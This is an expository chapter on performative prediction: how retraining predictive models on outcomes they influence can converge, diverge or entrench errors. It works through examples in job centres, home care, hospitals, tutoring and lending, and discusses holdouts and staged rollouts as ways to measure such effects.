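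How bad can a stable model be? An example from Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024), in *Introduction to Performative Prediction*, gives the worst case. In job-centre terms, suppose the two groups don't differ at all, so that both would find work at a rate of 50% if the centre predicted 50%. But the centre's influence is much stronger, and each 10 points of prediction now moves the actual rate by 8. If the model predicts $0.5+\theta$ for group A and $0.5-\theta$ for group B, its error after deployment is

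$$0.25 + (1-2\times 0.8)\,\theta^2 = 0.25 - 0.6\,\theta^2$$

If the first model predicts 100% for A and 0% for B, the actual rates are 90% and 10%, and the error is 0.10. The retrained model predicts 90% and 10%, which produces rates of 82% and 18% and an error of 0.154. The next model has an error of 0.189. Each new model fits the latest data perfectly but has a higher error than the one before, until retraining settles on 50% for everyone, with an error of 0.25, the highest that any of these models can have.

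This is the best available result for the jobseekers, because their chances no longer depend on a groundless guess about their group. An official who monitored only the error would have stopped the retraining at the start.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, proved that the gap between a stable model and the optimal one can be arbitrarily large, even when the loss function is well behaved. Perdomo and colleagues had shown that the two always lie within a certain distance of each other, but this limit depends on how strongly the loss reacts to changes in the data. Miller and colleagues found cases where the limit is too wide to be informative.

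### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the population, meaning how far the data shift for each unit of change in the model. The earth mover's distance measures this shift as the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another. The constant $\gamma$ is how sharply the loss rises as a model moves away from the best fit, and $L$ is how much the slope of the loss changes when the data shift. The condition requires people's response to a change in the model to be weak compared with how firmly the data determine the best model. For a single prediction with squared error, both $\gamma$ and $L$ equal 1 after scaling, and the condition reduces to the one for the invented restaurant city, where errors died out if $|k|$ was below 1.

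Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon L/\gamma$. If that factor is 0.2, three rounds remove 99% of the distance. If it is 0.8, the same progress can take 21 rounds, or 21 years for an agency that retrains annually.

Convergence is also little evidence that a model is good. Miller and colleagues found that a search for the optimal model is guaranteed to be straightforward only if the sensitivity is below $\gamma/(2L)$, half the convergence threshold, and the data respond to the model in a regular way. Between the two thresholds, retraining converges but may converge to the worst model available. The job centre with the strong influence is in this range, because its sensitivity of 0.8 lies between 0.5 and 1.

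The condition fails altogether when an agency acts on a cutoff, because a tiny change in a prediction can then produce a large change in the outcome. In an extreme version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a school tutors every student if the model predicts a graduation rate of 50% or less. All tutored students graduate and no others do. If the model predicts 0%, everyone is tutored and graduates, so the next model predicts 100%. The school then tutors nobody, and nobody graduates. The predictions keep alternating between 0% and 100%, and no stable model exists.

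Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, propose keeping all past models and picking one at random for each prediction. They prove that such a mixture becomes stable in the long run, however people respond, provided that the training method does nearly as well over time as the best single model would have done in hindsight. Retraining on all past data instead of the latest batch is one such method. In the school example, it gives predictions of 0%, 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60% and so on, approaching 50%.

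Although the model has become stable, the graduation rate still flips between 100% and 0% with every cohort, because the predictions keep landing on either side of the cutoff. Randomizing also means that two identical students can get different decisions by chance, which a school would have to justify to their parents.

### Retraining towards a stable signal

These results leave open what happens when a model's influence is strong and smooth. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) answers this for outcomes that have two parts: a stable signal, which doesn't depend on the model, and the model's own influence.

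Suppose a city predicts how many hours of home care each older resident will use and allocates carers accordingly. Residents use more hours if they need more, but also if the city offers more. Let $f^*(x)$ be the stable signal for a resident with features $x$, and let $f_t(x)$ be the current prediction. The average recorded use is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x] = \alpha f^*(x) + \beta f_t(x)$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the signal and $\beta$ the strength of the feedback. The city fits its next model by squared error, plus a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions. Statisticians call such a penalty regularization and normally use it to keep a model from chasing noise. For each kind of resident, the new prediction $a$ minimises

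$$\big(a - \alpha f^* - \beta f_t\big)^2 + \delta a^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(1+\delta)\,a = \alpha f^* + \beta f_t$, and therefore

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

At a fixed point the prediction no longer changes, so $f_{t+1} = f_t = f$. Solving for $f$ gives

$$f = \frac{\alpha f^*}{1+\delta-\beta}$$

Each round multiplies the distance from this point by $\beta/(1+\delta)$. Retraining therefore converges if $|\beta| < 1+\delta$. Otherwise, it converges only if it starts at the fixed point. The table uses $\alpha = 0.2$ and a first model that predicts exactly $f^*$. It gives all predictions as multiples of $f^*$.

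| Retrainings | $\beta = 0.9$, $\delta = 0$ | $\beta = 1.1$, $\delta = 0$ | $\beta = 1.1$, $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 0.867 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 1.63 | 0.769 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 1.99 | 0.697 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 5.78 | 0.522 |
| 20 | 1.88 | 18.18 | 0.501 |
| Limit | 2 | none | 0.5 |

With $\beta = 0.9$, predictions settle at $0.2/(1-0.9) = 2$ times the signal, even though the model's influence is more than four times as strong as the signal. With $\beta = 1.1$, they grow without limit, but adding a penalty of 0.5 makes them settle at $0.2/(1.5-1.1) = 0.5$ times the signal. In both cases where predictions settle, a resident with twice the signal ends up with twice the prediction, so the ranking of residents is right whatever the first model was. This is Hardt's main result. His example is a website where clicks depend 90% on how prominently the site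 displays an item and 10% on the item's quality. Repeated retraining should still end up ranking items by quality.

The penalized model preserves the ranking but not the actual values. At its fixed point, the city predicts 0.5 and residents use $0.2 + 1.1 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. Recorded use there is always $1+\delta$ times the prediction, so the forecasts are a third too low for everyone. Dropping the penalty to correct this would restart the runaway growth.

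As an alternative for agencies that only need a ranking, Hardt proposes rescaling all predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. The rescaled model then converges to the direction of the stable signal however strong the positive feedback is, as long as the feedback is the same for everyone and the first model isn't the exact reverse of the signal. Convergence slows as the feedback grows relative to the signal.

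### Equal need, unequal influence

The ranking comes out right only because $\beta$ was the same for every resident. Hardt shows that if the feedback varies, each group has its own fixed point,

$$f(x) = \frac{s(x)}{1+\delta-\beta(x)}$$

where $s(x) = \alpha(x) f^*(x)$ is the part of the outcome that the model doesn't influence.

Two hypothetical districts have equal need, which accounts for 0.2 hours of care a day per resident whatever the model predicts. In the first, carers are scarce and many of the allocated hours go unfilled, so $\beta = 0.5$. The second has plenty of carers, so $\beta = 0.9$.

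| | First district ($\beta = 0.5$) | Second district ($\beta = 0.9$) | Second district's share of a proportional budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 0.2 hours | 0.2 hours | 50% |
| Prediction, $\delta = 0$ | 0.4 hours | 2.0 hours | 83% |
| Prediction, $\delta = 0.5$ | 0.2 hours | 0.33 hours | 62.5% |

Without a penalty, the second district appears to need five times as much care as the first. If the ranking determines funding, the first district, where care was already hard to get, receives lower priority unless its true need is more than five times the second's. The model's predictions match recorded use exactly in both districts, so checking accuracy by district would reveal no error.

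The penalty narrows the gap between the two districts' predictions but doesn't close it, though by coincidence it gives the right number for the first district. A city that funds only the district with the higher score would still give all its money to the second. Raising the penalty to $\delta = 5$ would bring the predictions within 8% of each other, but both would be about two minutes of care a day, which is useless for planning. Rescaling doesn't help either, because it changes both predictions by the same factor.

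Hardt states that with unequal feedback the stable model need not point in the direction of the signal. This matters more for public services than the convergence theorem, because influence usually differs between groups, depending on staffing, trust, transport and how closely an agency watches people. The remedy is to estimate $\beta$ for each group and multiply the group's settled prediction by $1+\delta-\beta$ to undo its effect. In the example, this returns 0.2 for both districts.

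### Reading the strength of a loop from three versions

Hardt's recursion makes the estimate surprisingly easy. Subtract one round from the next and the stable signal cancels:

$$f_{t+2} - f_{t+1} = \frac{\beta}{1+\delta}\,\big(f_{t+1} - f_t\big)$$

So the city can calculate $\beta$ from the ratio of two successive changes. In the last column of the earlier table, the first three versions predict 1, 0.867 and 0.769. The prediction falls by 0.133 and then by 0.098. The second fall is 73.3% of the first, and $0.733 \times 1.5 = 1.1$, which is the correct $\beta$. The stable part is then $1.5 \times (0.867 - 0.733 \times 1) = 0.2$. The city can therefore estimate the loop after two retrainings instead of waiting for the predictions to converge, and the method works even if they diverge.

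With many residents, the ratio $b$ pools the changes over all of them:

$$b = \frac{\sum_i \big(f_{t+2}(x_i)-f_{t+1}(x_i)\big)\big(f_{t+1}(x_i)-f_t(x_i)\big)}{\sum_i \big(f_{t+1}(x_i)-f_t(x_i)\big)^2}, \qquad \beta = (1+\delta)\,b$$

Repeating the calculation within each district gives that district's $\beta$. To do this, an agency has to keep its old models, score the same reference group of cases with all three versions, and train each version only on data gathered while the previous version was in use. Few agencies could do this without planning for it, but none of the steps is expensive.

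The formula assumes unlimited data. In practice, each model has some random error, and once retraining has nearly settled, the changes between versions are too small to distinguish from that error. An agency would therefore learn most from the first few retrainings, or from those that follow a deliberate change to the model.

Drift in the environment is a worse problem. Suppose there is no feedback but the population is ageing, so that average need rises from 1.0 to 1.1 to 1.2 hours, and three successive models predict these numbers. The two changes are equal, so their ratio is 1, and with no penalty the city concludes that $\beta = 1$, the threshold for a runaway loop. Drift can also hide a strong loop. With $\beta = 0.9$ and no penalty, predictions should go from 1 to 1.1 to 1.19. If the stable part happens to fall from 0.2 to 0.11 before the second retraining, the third model again predicts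 1.1, the second change is zero, and the city concludes that $\beta = 0$. Hardt says that when the signal or the feedback varies over time, the ratio no longer isolates $\beta$ unless the analyst can restrict how they vary.

Other methods try to distinguish changes caused by the model from other changes. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) looks for model-caused drift in data streams, and *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes detecting performativity through interventions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a third approach, in which the analyst records every prediction and uses it as an extra input when modelling the outcome. If people with the same features received different predictions, the difference in their outcomes measures the predictions' influence.

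The method can fail because a fixed formula gives people with the same features the same prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list conditions under which it still works, such as when the agency adds some randomness or the model outputs a few categories instead of a smooth score. The guarantees don't hold for a smooth, fixed score. An agency that wants to measure its feedback loop later should therefore decide before deployment to store its predictions and vary some of them.

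### Populations that also change by themselves

Drift isn't only a nuisance, because data that the model doesn't influence can also calm a loop. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study a mixture in which a share $w_t$ of the data comes from outside the model's influence:

$$D_t(\theta) = (1-w_t)\,D(\theta) + w_t P_t$$

Here $P_t$ is the outside part, which may change over time. Each round of retraining now multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most $(1-w_t)\,\varepsilon L/\gamma$. If the original factor was 1.1, which is too high for guaranteed convergence, an outside share of 20% lowers it to 0.88. Residents' crime reports had a similar effect in the urn model of police patrols.

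But the stable model now moves whenever the outside part changes, and retraining is always one round behind. Lee and Zrnic measure the effect of this lag as regret, the total extra error compared with using each round's stable model. They show that regret stays bounded if the outside part is nearly constant and can be large if the outside part changes sharply between rounds.

They tested this with records of 30,000 credit-card customers and simulated customers who adjust what they can to get a better score. A larger outside share reduced the regret when the outside population stayed the same, but increased it when that population was redrawn at random every round. So frequent retraining suits a city whose population changes slowly, but in a city hit by repeated shocks, each new model fits conditions that have already passed. The customers' responses were assumed, not observed, so the experiment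 illustrates the theorem but doesn't measure a real loop.

Hardt applies the same idea to language models that learn partly from text written by earlier versions. For example, a city office might train a model on its outgoing letters, where staff write 10% and the model writes the rest. If the office trains only on the latest batch, the difference between the model's writing and the staff's shrinks by 10% each round and halves in about seven rounds.

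If the office keeps its whole archive, as most offices do, progress is far slower. If the archive starts at the size of one batch, Hardt's formula gives about 1,500 rounds to halve the difference. The old letters keep passing on the first model's habits, and each new batch is a smaller share of the total. Fresh human data would still close the difference eventually, but to see the effect within a person's career, the office would have to give recent human-written letters more weight.

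### How far an agency can move people

Estimates of $\beta$ depend on a particular formula for the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a more general measure, performative power, which is the largest average change that a decision-maker could cause in people's data by choosing a different action:

$$P = \sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{dist}\big(z(u),\,z_f(u)\big)\big]$$

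$U$ is the group of people and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of actions under study. $z(u)$ is a person's data as things stand, and $z_f(u)$ is the same person's data if the decision-maker took action $f$. The investigator chooses how to measure distance, for example in hours of care or clicks. Measuring $P$ doesn't require understanding how the influence works. Because $P$ is the largest effect over all the actions, an experiment with any one of them gives a lower bound on $P$. In the home-care example, raising every prediction by an hour would raise recorded use by 0.5 hours in the first district and 0.9 in the second. If the districts are the same size, the city's performative power is at least 0.7 hours per resident.

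The measure comes from work on digital markets. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner estimate how much of a shopping site's traffic Google could redirect by ranking the site lower. In the experiments they use, consistent down-ranking diverted as much as 66% of clicks from the top position, which they reduce by a fifth to allow for the second position. They assume that 80% of the site's referrals come from Google and that 70% of those arrive while the site is in the top two results. The result is $0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.66$, or about 30% of the traffic.

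A decision-maker can gain from steering only as much as its performative power allows. If it has none, it can predict better only by learning. In a simple economic model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two firms offering identical services have none because users can leave. Most public agencies are monopolies. A resident who dislikes how the tax office scores returns can't switch to another tax office, so rules or oversight have to limit the agency's steering in place of market pressure.

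### What the stable signal is worth

Hardt's result shows that strong feedback need not end in a runaway, but many public systems don't meet its conditions. Every kind of case must stay in the data, so the result doesn't apply to a lender that never sees what happens to the applicants it refuses. There must also be a stable signal for retraining to return to. The urn model without residents' reports has none, because every part of the record depends on the patrols.

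Where a stable signal exists, it is unaffected by the model but may still be a poor proxy. Retraining can remove distortions that the model added, but not those that were already in the label. For example, the wide gap between Chicago's strict and lenient inspectors existed before the model did. A retraining process that removed all of the model's influence would preserve that gap and rank restaurants partly by who inspects them. The same problem arises when health costs are used as a proxy for health needs, or when crime counts come from neighbourhoods where few victims go to the police.

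In his thesis *Performative Prediction: Theory and Practice*, Perdomo (2023) evaluated Wisconsin's early warning system, which predicts in middle school whether a student will graduate from high school on time. More than half of US public high schools use similar tools. Using over a decade of data, he found that the predictions were highly accurate but found no evidence that they had improved graduation rates. Most of the variation in students' chances of graduating on time came from differences in resources and wealth between schools, so telling a poor school which of its students were at risk added little.

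Farina and Perdomo, by contrast, use Wisconsin as an example of graduation rates that jump at the cutoff for extra help. This is hard to reconcile with the thesis, so it is safer to treat the jump as an illustration of the mathematics than as proof that the help worked.

If the dropout warning system had worked, its predictions would have looked less accurate, because a warning that leads to effective help prevents the dropout it predicted and is then recorded as a false alarm. A model retrained on those records learns to rate similar students as low risk, although their risk is low only because of the help. Evaluators therefore can't tell from stability, convergence or low error whether a programme prevents dropout or only predicts it.

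### Steering on purpose

An agency whose predictions change outcomes could try to choose how they change. Perdomo's thesis treats this as a legitimate aim. It describes methods that first learn how outcomes respond to predictions and then find the best decision rule for whichever goal an official selects, so the same data can serve several goals. This learning is difficult because the agency can learn little from one model's data about the effects of another, so it has to try out different models. In a method that Lee and Zrnic analyze, it would split the population in half, give each half a slightly different model, compare the errors and adjust towards the better model. The agency could compare some measure of how people fare instead of the errors, but it would still be experimenting on the people in both halves.

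Steering outcomes through the predictions themselves can also require forecasts that are badly wrong. In the job centre example, group A's natural advantage was 60% to 40%, and each 10 points of prediction moved the job rate by 3. To bring both groups to 50%, the centre would have to predict about 17% for group A and 83% for group B, and these forecasts would work only as long as the staff believed them. Fybish and Susnjak report a similar objection from the researcher Khosrowi, that letting values shape a model can undermine its credibility. He also objects to the opposite policy of cancelling out every effect a prediction has, since that may throw away the benefits.

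A cleaner solution is to forecast the outcome of each possible decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) uses the example of a Covid forecast. Suppose officials order social distancing whenever the predicted chance of a large wave exceeds 50%, and distancing always prevents the wave. Then no single forecast can be right, because a high one leads to distancing, which prevents the wave, and a low one lets the wave happen. But a forecaster who predicts a wave without distancing and no wave with it is right whatever the officials do.

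The job centre could likewise predict each person's chance of finding work with and without extra help. It could then choose openly whether to help those who would gain the most or those with the worst prospects, without anyone having to distort a number. However, the centre would still see only one of the two outcomes for each person. If it always helps the same kind of people, it never learns how they would have done without help, so the problem of selective labels returns.

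## Predictions that confirm themselves, and how to measure outcomes independently

Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients as hopeless. If doctors treated them, 40 would die, and the flag's precision, meaning the share of flagged patients who die, would be 40%. Instead, doctors trust the flag and withhold treatment, so 80 die and the precision is 80%. The model looks twice as good by this measure because withholding treatment caused 40 more deaths.

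The hospital recorded every death, so it doesn't have a selective labels problem, and the effect appeared without any retraining. But the hospital doesn't know how each patient would have fared under the other decision. The surest way to find out is to keep treating some of the patients the model predicts will die.

### How a harmful model stays accurate

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this happens. Their example is a medical centre that wants to reduce overtreatment in end-stage cancer and keeps radiotherapy for patients with a good chance of surviving six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse outlook, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats the people who benefit least.

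The usual test of such a model is its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better outlook than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

To see what happens to the AUC, add a second group of 100 patients to the opening example. The model gives them a better outlook, they keep their treatment, and 20 of them die. When everyone gets treatment, there are 140 survivors and 60 deaths. Once the hospital acts on the flag, there are 100 of each:

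$$\text{AUC}_{\text{before}} = \frac{80\cdot 40 + \tfrac12(80\cdot 20 + 60\cdot 40)}{140\cdot 60} = 0.62, \qquad \text{AUC}_{\text{after}} = \frac{80\cdot 80 + \tfrac12(80\cdot 20 + 20\cdot 80)}{100\cdot 100} = 0.80$$

The general result assumes that patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, that the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and that it now treats only patients whose score is above a threshold. Only one group's treatment then changes, and the AUC rises if that group's outcomes move further from the other group's. Suppose the treatment helps everyone at least a little, and the hospital starts reserving it for patients with a good outlook. The patients who lose the treatment then do worse, but the AUC can't fall, however good or bad the model was on the old data.

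Whether a change in AUC is good news depends on what the hospital did before:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

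The last row includes models that, like an effective dropout warning, look less accurate because they work. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns that patients with sepsis may develop dangerously low blood pressure, which doctors then prevent with fluids and steroids. The paper suggests measuring how often clinicians follow the warnings, because poor accuracy combined with high adherence may be a sign of success.

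van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for working out afterwards whether a model did harm, and advise against relying on it for new models. Few hospitals treated literally everyone or no one before, and real patients differ in more than one way. In their simulations, though, harmful models kept or improved their AUC without any extreme treatment effects, sometimes gaining more than 0.1.

Checking calibration is a better way to detect a change in outcomes than checking the AUC. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 60% chance of survival, 60% survive. In the opening example, the model gave the flagged group a 60% chance and only 20% survived, so a calibration check would catch the change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model of this kind is calibrated both before and after deployment, using it didn't change outcomes, either because nobody's treatment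 changed or because it changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. An agency that requires calibration at both points is therefore selecting models that don't change outcomes.

Retraining removes this warning sign, because a model refitted to the new records predicts a 20% chance of survival for the flagged group and is calibrated again.

### Clinical models retrained on their own effects

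Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate a self-confirming prediction with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hypothetical hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. Its model estimates a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. The new model is performatively stable, meaning that it fits the data it produces. Better ECMO machines wouldn't change its predictions, because no such patient is connected to one.

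*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated self-confirming predictions using records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the doctor trusted it, the simulation changed the patient's record from survival to death. A model updated every year did much better than one frozen after 1997 without this feedback loop, but did worse with it.

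In another run, the model was set to raise false alarms for 20% of survivors. Over 50 updates, the false alarm rate kept climbing while the AUC stayed level. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so if every score drifts upward together, it stays the same while more patients cross the alarm threshold.

Suppose a model predicts which of 1,000 patients will die, and doctors withdraw care from everyone it flags. Of these patients, 100 will die whatever anyone does, and the model flags 60 of them. It also flags 180 of the other 900, a false alarm rate of 20%, and all 180 die because they lose care they would have survived with. The hospital records 280 deaths. The model's true precision is 60 out of 240, or 25%, but its recorded precision is 100% because every patient it flagged died.

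As Adam and colleagues say, their simulation is a worst case, because every false alarm that doctors trust ends in a death. False alarms rose much more slowly when doctors sometimes overruled the model. Refitting the model to only the latest year of data was among the worst ways to update it, although other researchers had recommended this for keeping up with changes in record-keeping.

The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a similar simulation at Mount Sinai in New York, which used data on 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. After being retrained once, a mortality model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged) at a fixed sensitivity of 90%. Using one model can also distort the data used to train another. If a hospital uses a model to prevent sepsis, it also prevents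 some of the deaths that would have followed, so a mortality model built later learns from altered records. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) shows that when a new score replaces one that already drives treatment, the new score is miscalibrated for the same reason.

A follow-up study, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), looked at what engineers can do about the problem. On the intensive-care data, the threshold with the best initial score on a standard measure had a 19% false alarm rate. A threshold with a 9% rate started slightly worse but gave better results on average after the first few years. Large neural networks deteriorated faster than simple models because they could memorize the false labels. Frequent updates did extra damage if the hospital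 discarded old records, but not if it kept its whole archive.

In both studies, the crudest repair was the most effective. It left every patient the model had flagged out of the next round of training. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, likewise concludes that removing outcomes the model may have affected could help. But this replaces corrupted labels with a selective sample, which gives the model no new evidence about the patients it rates most at risk. More sophisticated methods that tried to identify only the false labels did no better than chance on one data set in the 2022 study.

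Hospitals often run a silent trial before deployment, in which the model makes predictions that no clinician sees. The trial measures accuracy well, but it can't reveal a feedback loop because nobody acts on the predictions. Adam and colleagues suggest recording a clinician's opinion just before and just after the prediction appears, for a randomly chosen fraction of patients. The difference shows how much the prediction changes clinicians' opinions, but not whether the clinician or the model was right.

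### A tutor that sets easier work

In education, a low prediction can come true because it limits what the student is given to learn from. *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues, 2026) simulates 10,000 students working through 100 steps with an automated tutor, which estimates each student's ability from marked answers and sets questions to match. For a fifth of the students, the marking software rejects 5% of correct answers because of their non-standard English. These students start with the same distribution of ability as the rest, but the tutor underestimates their ability and sets easier questions, from which they learn less.

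Suppose the tutor aims for a marked success rate of $p^*$, and the software wrongly rejects a share $\varepsilon$ of correct answers. The tutor makes the work easier until the student's true success rate is $p^*/(1-\varepsilon)$. If students stop learning once the work is so easy that they get more than $s_{\max}$ right, learning stops when

$$\varepsilon \ge 1 - \frac{p^*}{s_{\max}}$$

With the study's default settings, $p^*$ is 50% and $s_{\max}$ is about 52%, which gives a threshold of 4%. These settings imply that a student who gets 53% of questions right learns nothing, which is hard to believe. The main simulation uses a gentler curve but still assumes that learning drops off quickly as the work gets easier.

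By the end, the affected students reached an average ability of 0.884 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.922 for the rest. The tutor's estimates were further apart, at 0.593 and 0.682. Both were too low because the estimates lag behind students who are improving. When 15% of correct answers were rejected, the gap in ability was 0.147 instead of 0.038.

The lost learning depends heavily on the assumptions. When students could still learn slowly from work that was too easy, the ability gap shrank to 0.008. With a more accurate estimator, the gap didn't appear until the software rejected about 15% of correct answers. The tutor underestimated the affected students in all these versions, so this finding is more robust than the lost learning. If a school uses the tutor's record to decide who may take an advanced course, the underestimate matters even when students lose no learning.

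There is little evidence for the 5% figure. Kamalov and colleagues gave three small language models 40 correct answers, each written both in standard English and in a second-language style, and told the models to ignore grammar. One model rejected two of the 40 second-language answers, and the other two models rejected none.

The proposed remedy is for the tutor to probe any student it has rated well below the rest of the cohort for five steps. It sets a slightly harder question and raises its estimate if the student gets it right. This cut the gap from 0.038 to 0.003, while setting random questions a tenth of the time left it at 0.035. Students failed nearly half of the probes, which could discourage them. Even when each failure stopped all learning for five steps and lowered the tutor's estimate, the gap was only 0.008. But the same faulty software marks the probes, so students fail more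 of them unfairly as marking errors increase. Having a teacher mark a random sample of answers would give the school a measurement that doesn't depend on the software.

### Accurate warnings without an effect

Wisconsin's dropout warnings were accurate but seem to have changed little. Perdomo's thesis found no evidence that they raised graduation rates. Its explanation is that, within schools, a student's chance of graduating on time was "essentially independent of individual student performance".

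*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, a paper from the same project, gives a slightly more cautious estimate that the system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage. It does not rule out that the system had no effect. The paper also argues that the state could target help just as efficiently by school and district, without individual scores.

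Suppose 30% of students at one school drop out and 5% at another. Helping 300 randomly chosen students would reach about 90 future dropouts at the first school and about 15 at the second. If individual risk scores can't distinguish future dropouts from other students at the same school, they add nothing to choosing by school alone. Before paying for individual predictions, an agency should therefore compare them with the best rule based only on location, and measure the difference in people helped rather than in accuracy.

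### Randomized holdouts

A holdout is a randomly chosen set of cases decided without the system. Because chance alone determines which cases are in it, the difference in average outcomes between the holdout and all other cases is the effect of using the system. Comparing results before and after deployment can't isolate that effect, because other policies and general trends change over the same period.

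van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the cluster-randomized trial the best design for hospitals. It gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers, teams or hospitals instead of randomly chosen patients. Otherwise, a doctor who sees scores for some patients may start to treat similar patients the same way. This also answers an objection from Adam and colleagues that clinicians wouldn't accept randomness if two similar patients on the same ward got different predictions.

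A harm as large as the one in the opening example would show up with a couple of dozen patients in each group. Realistic effects need far more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in deaths from 44% to 40%, a trial needs about 2,400 patients per group. Patients of the same team also tend to have similar results, which multiplies that number by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of patients per team and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 50 patients per team and a correlation of 0.02, the trial needs nearly twice as many, about 4,700 per group. If following up each patient costs \$50, that comes to \$470,000. Balcarcel and colleagues add that a trial can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

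The ethical objection to a holdout is that it denies people a system that might help them. If the model cuts deaths from 44% to 40%, about 188 people in a comparison group of 4,700 die who would have lived with it. But if it raises deaths by the same amount, the holdout saves about 188 people, and nobody knows before the trial which is true. Deploying the model everywhere is also an experiment on patients, but without a comparison group. These arguments for a holdout no longer apply once the model's effect is clear, so a trial needs a rule for stopping early.

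Holdout cases can also serve as training data that the model hasn't altered. A small permanent holdout would therefore let a hospital retrain the model without discarding the data on every flagged patient.

### Why a strict cut-off stops learning

A holdout is less suitable where the system's decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome, as with loans. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus et al., 2020) shows that if a lender starts with an imperfect model, accepts everyone above a cut-off and no one below it, and retrains on the results, it may never reach the best policy.

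Suppose a public loan fund breaks even at a repayment rate of 80%. Its model estimates that a certain type of applicant has a 70% chance of repaying, but the true figure is 90%. The fund refuses all of these applicants, so it never gets the repayment data that would correct the model's estimate.

Kilbertus and colleagues propose learning a decision rule that is partly random. In one version, the lender accepts everyone above the cut-off and accepts applicants below it with a probability that falls as their scores fall. Every kind of applicant then has some chance of a loan, so the results can be weighted by the inverse of the probability of acceptance.

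If 1,000 such applicants apply in a year and the fund accepts 5% of them at random, it makes 50 extra loans of \$5,000 each. If the model is right, about 15 borrowers will default and the fund will lose at most about \$75,000. If the true repayment rate is 90%, about 45 will repay. A result that good would occur less than once in a thousand years if the model were right, so one year is enough to expose the error.

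Accepting only people just below the cut-off is cheaper, because the fund expects to lose very little on an applicant with a 79% chance of repaying. But this shows only whether the cut-off is slightly too high, so it would never uncover the mistake in the example, where the model's estimate is 10 points below the cut-off. A sensible compromise is to accept many applicants just below the cut-off and a few much further below it.

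An agency that records outcomes on both sides of a cut-off, as schools do with graduation, may be able to measure the effect of extra help without assigning it by lottery. Students just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, so a jump in graduation rates there measures the effect of the help. This works only near the cut-off, and only if staff can't adjust scores to move a student across it.

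A lottery treats equal people unequally, but a strict cut-off also separates people whose scores differ by less than the model's margin of error, and it does so in the same direction every year. If the extra loans come on top of the usual ones, nobody loses a loan because of the lottery. Borrowers can still be hurt by a loan they can't repay, so the fund should limit the amounts and explain to borrowers how it chose them. The case for a lottery is weaker for bail, where a random release may endanger someone else. A court might accept a lottery among defendants whom judges came close to releasing, but it couldn't justify detaining people at random.

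### Staged rollout

Agencies rarely install a system everywhere on the same day. If they randomize the order, the offices still waiting can be compared with those that have switched, and both go through the same seasons and economic changes. This comparison measures the effect of adopting the system over the first months, including its effect on staff.

Suppose 12 job centres adopt a model, three at the start of each quarter. The nine that wait go without it for a combined 18 of the year's 48 office-quarters. If using the model would help 10 more people per office find work each quarter, the delay means 180 fewer people find work. Most of the extra money goes on running two procedures side by side for nine months and keeping comparable records in both.

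If training and installation have to proceed office by office anyway, some offices must go last, and drawing lots for the order is fairer than starting with the best-connected districts. People served by the last offices could still fairly complain about the wait, though they will have benefited from it if the early results are bad.

The main weakness of a staged rollout is that the comparison ends when the last office switches. A feedback loop that needs several rounds of retraining may not have appeared by then. An agency that plans to retrain should therefore keep a few offices, or a small share of cases, outside the system after the rollout ends.

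### Tax audits

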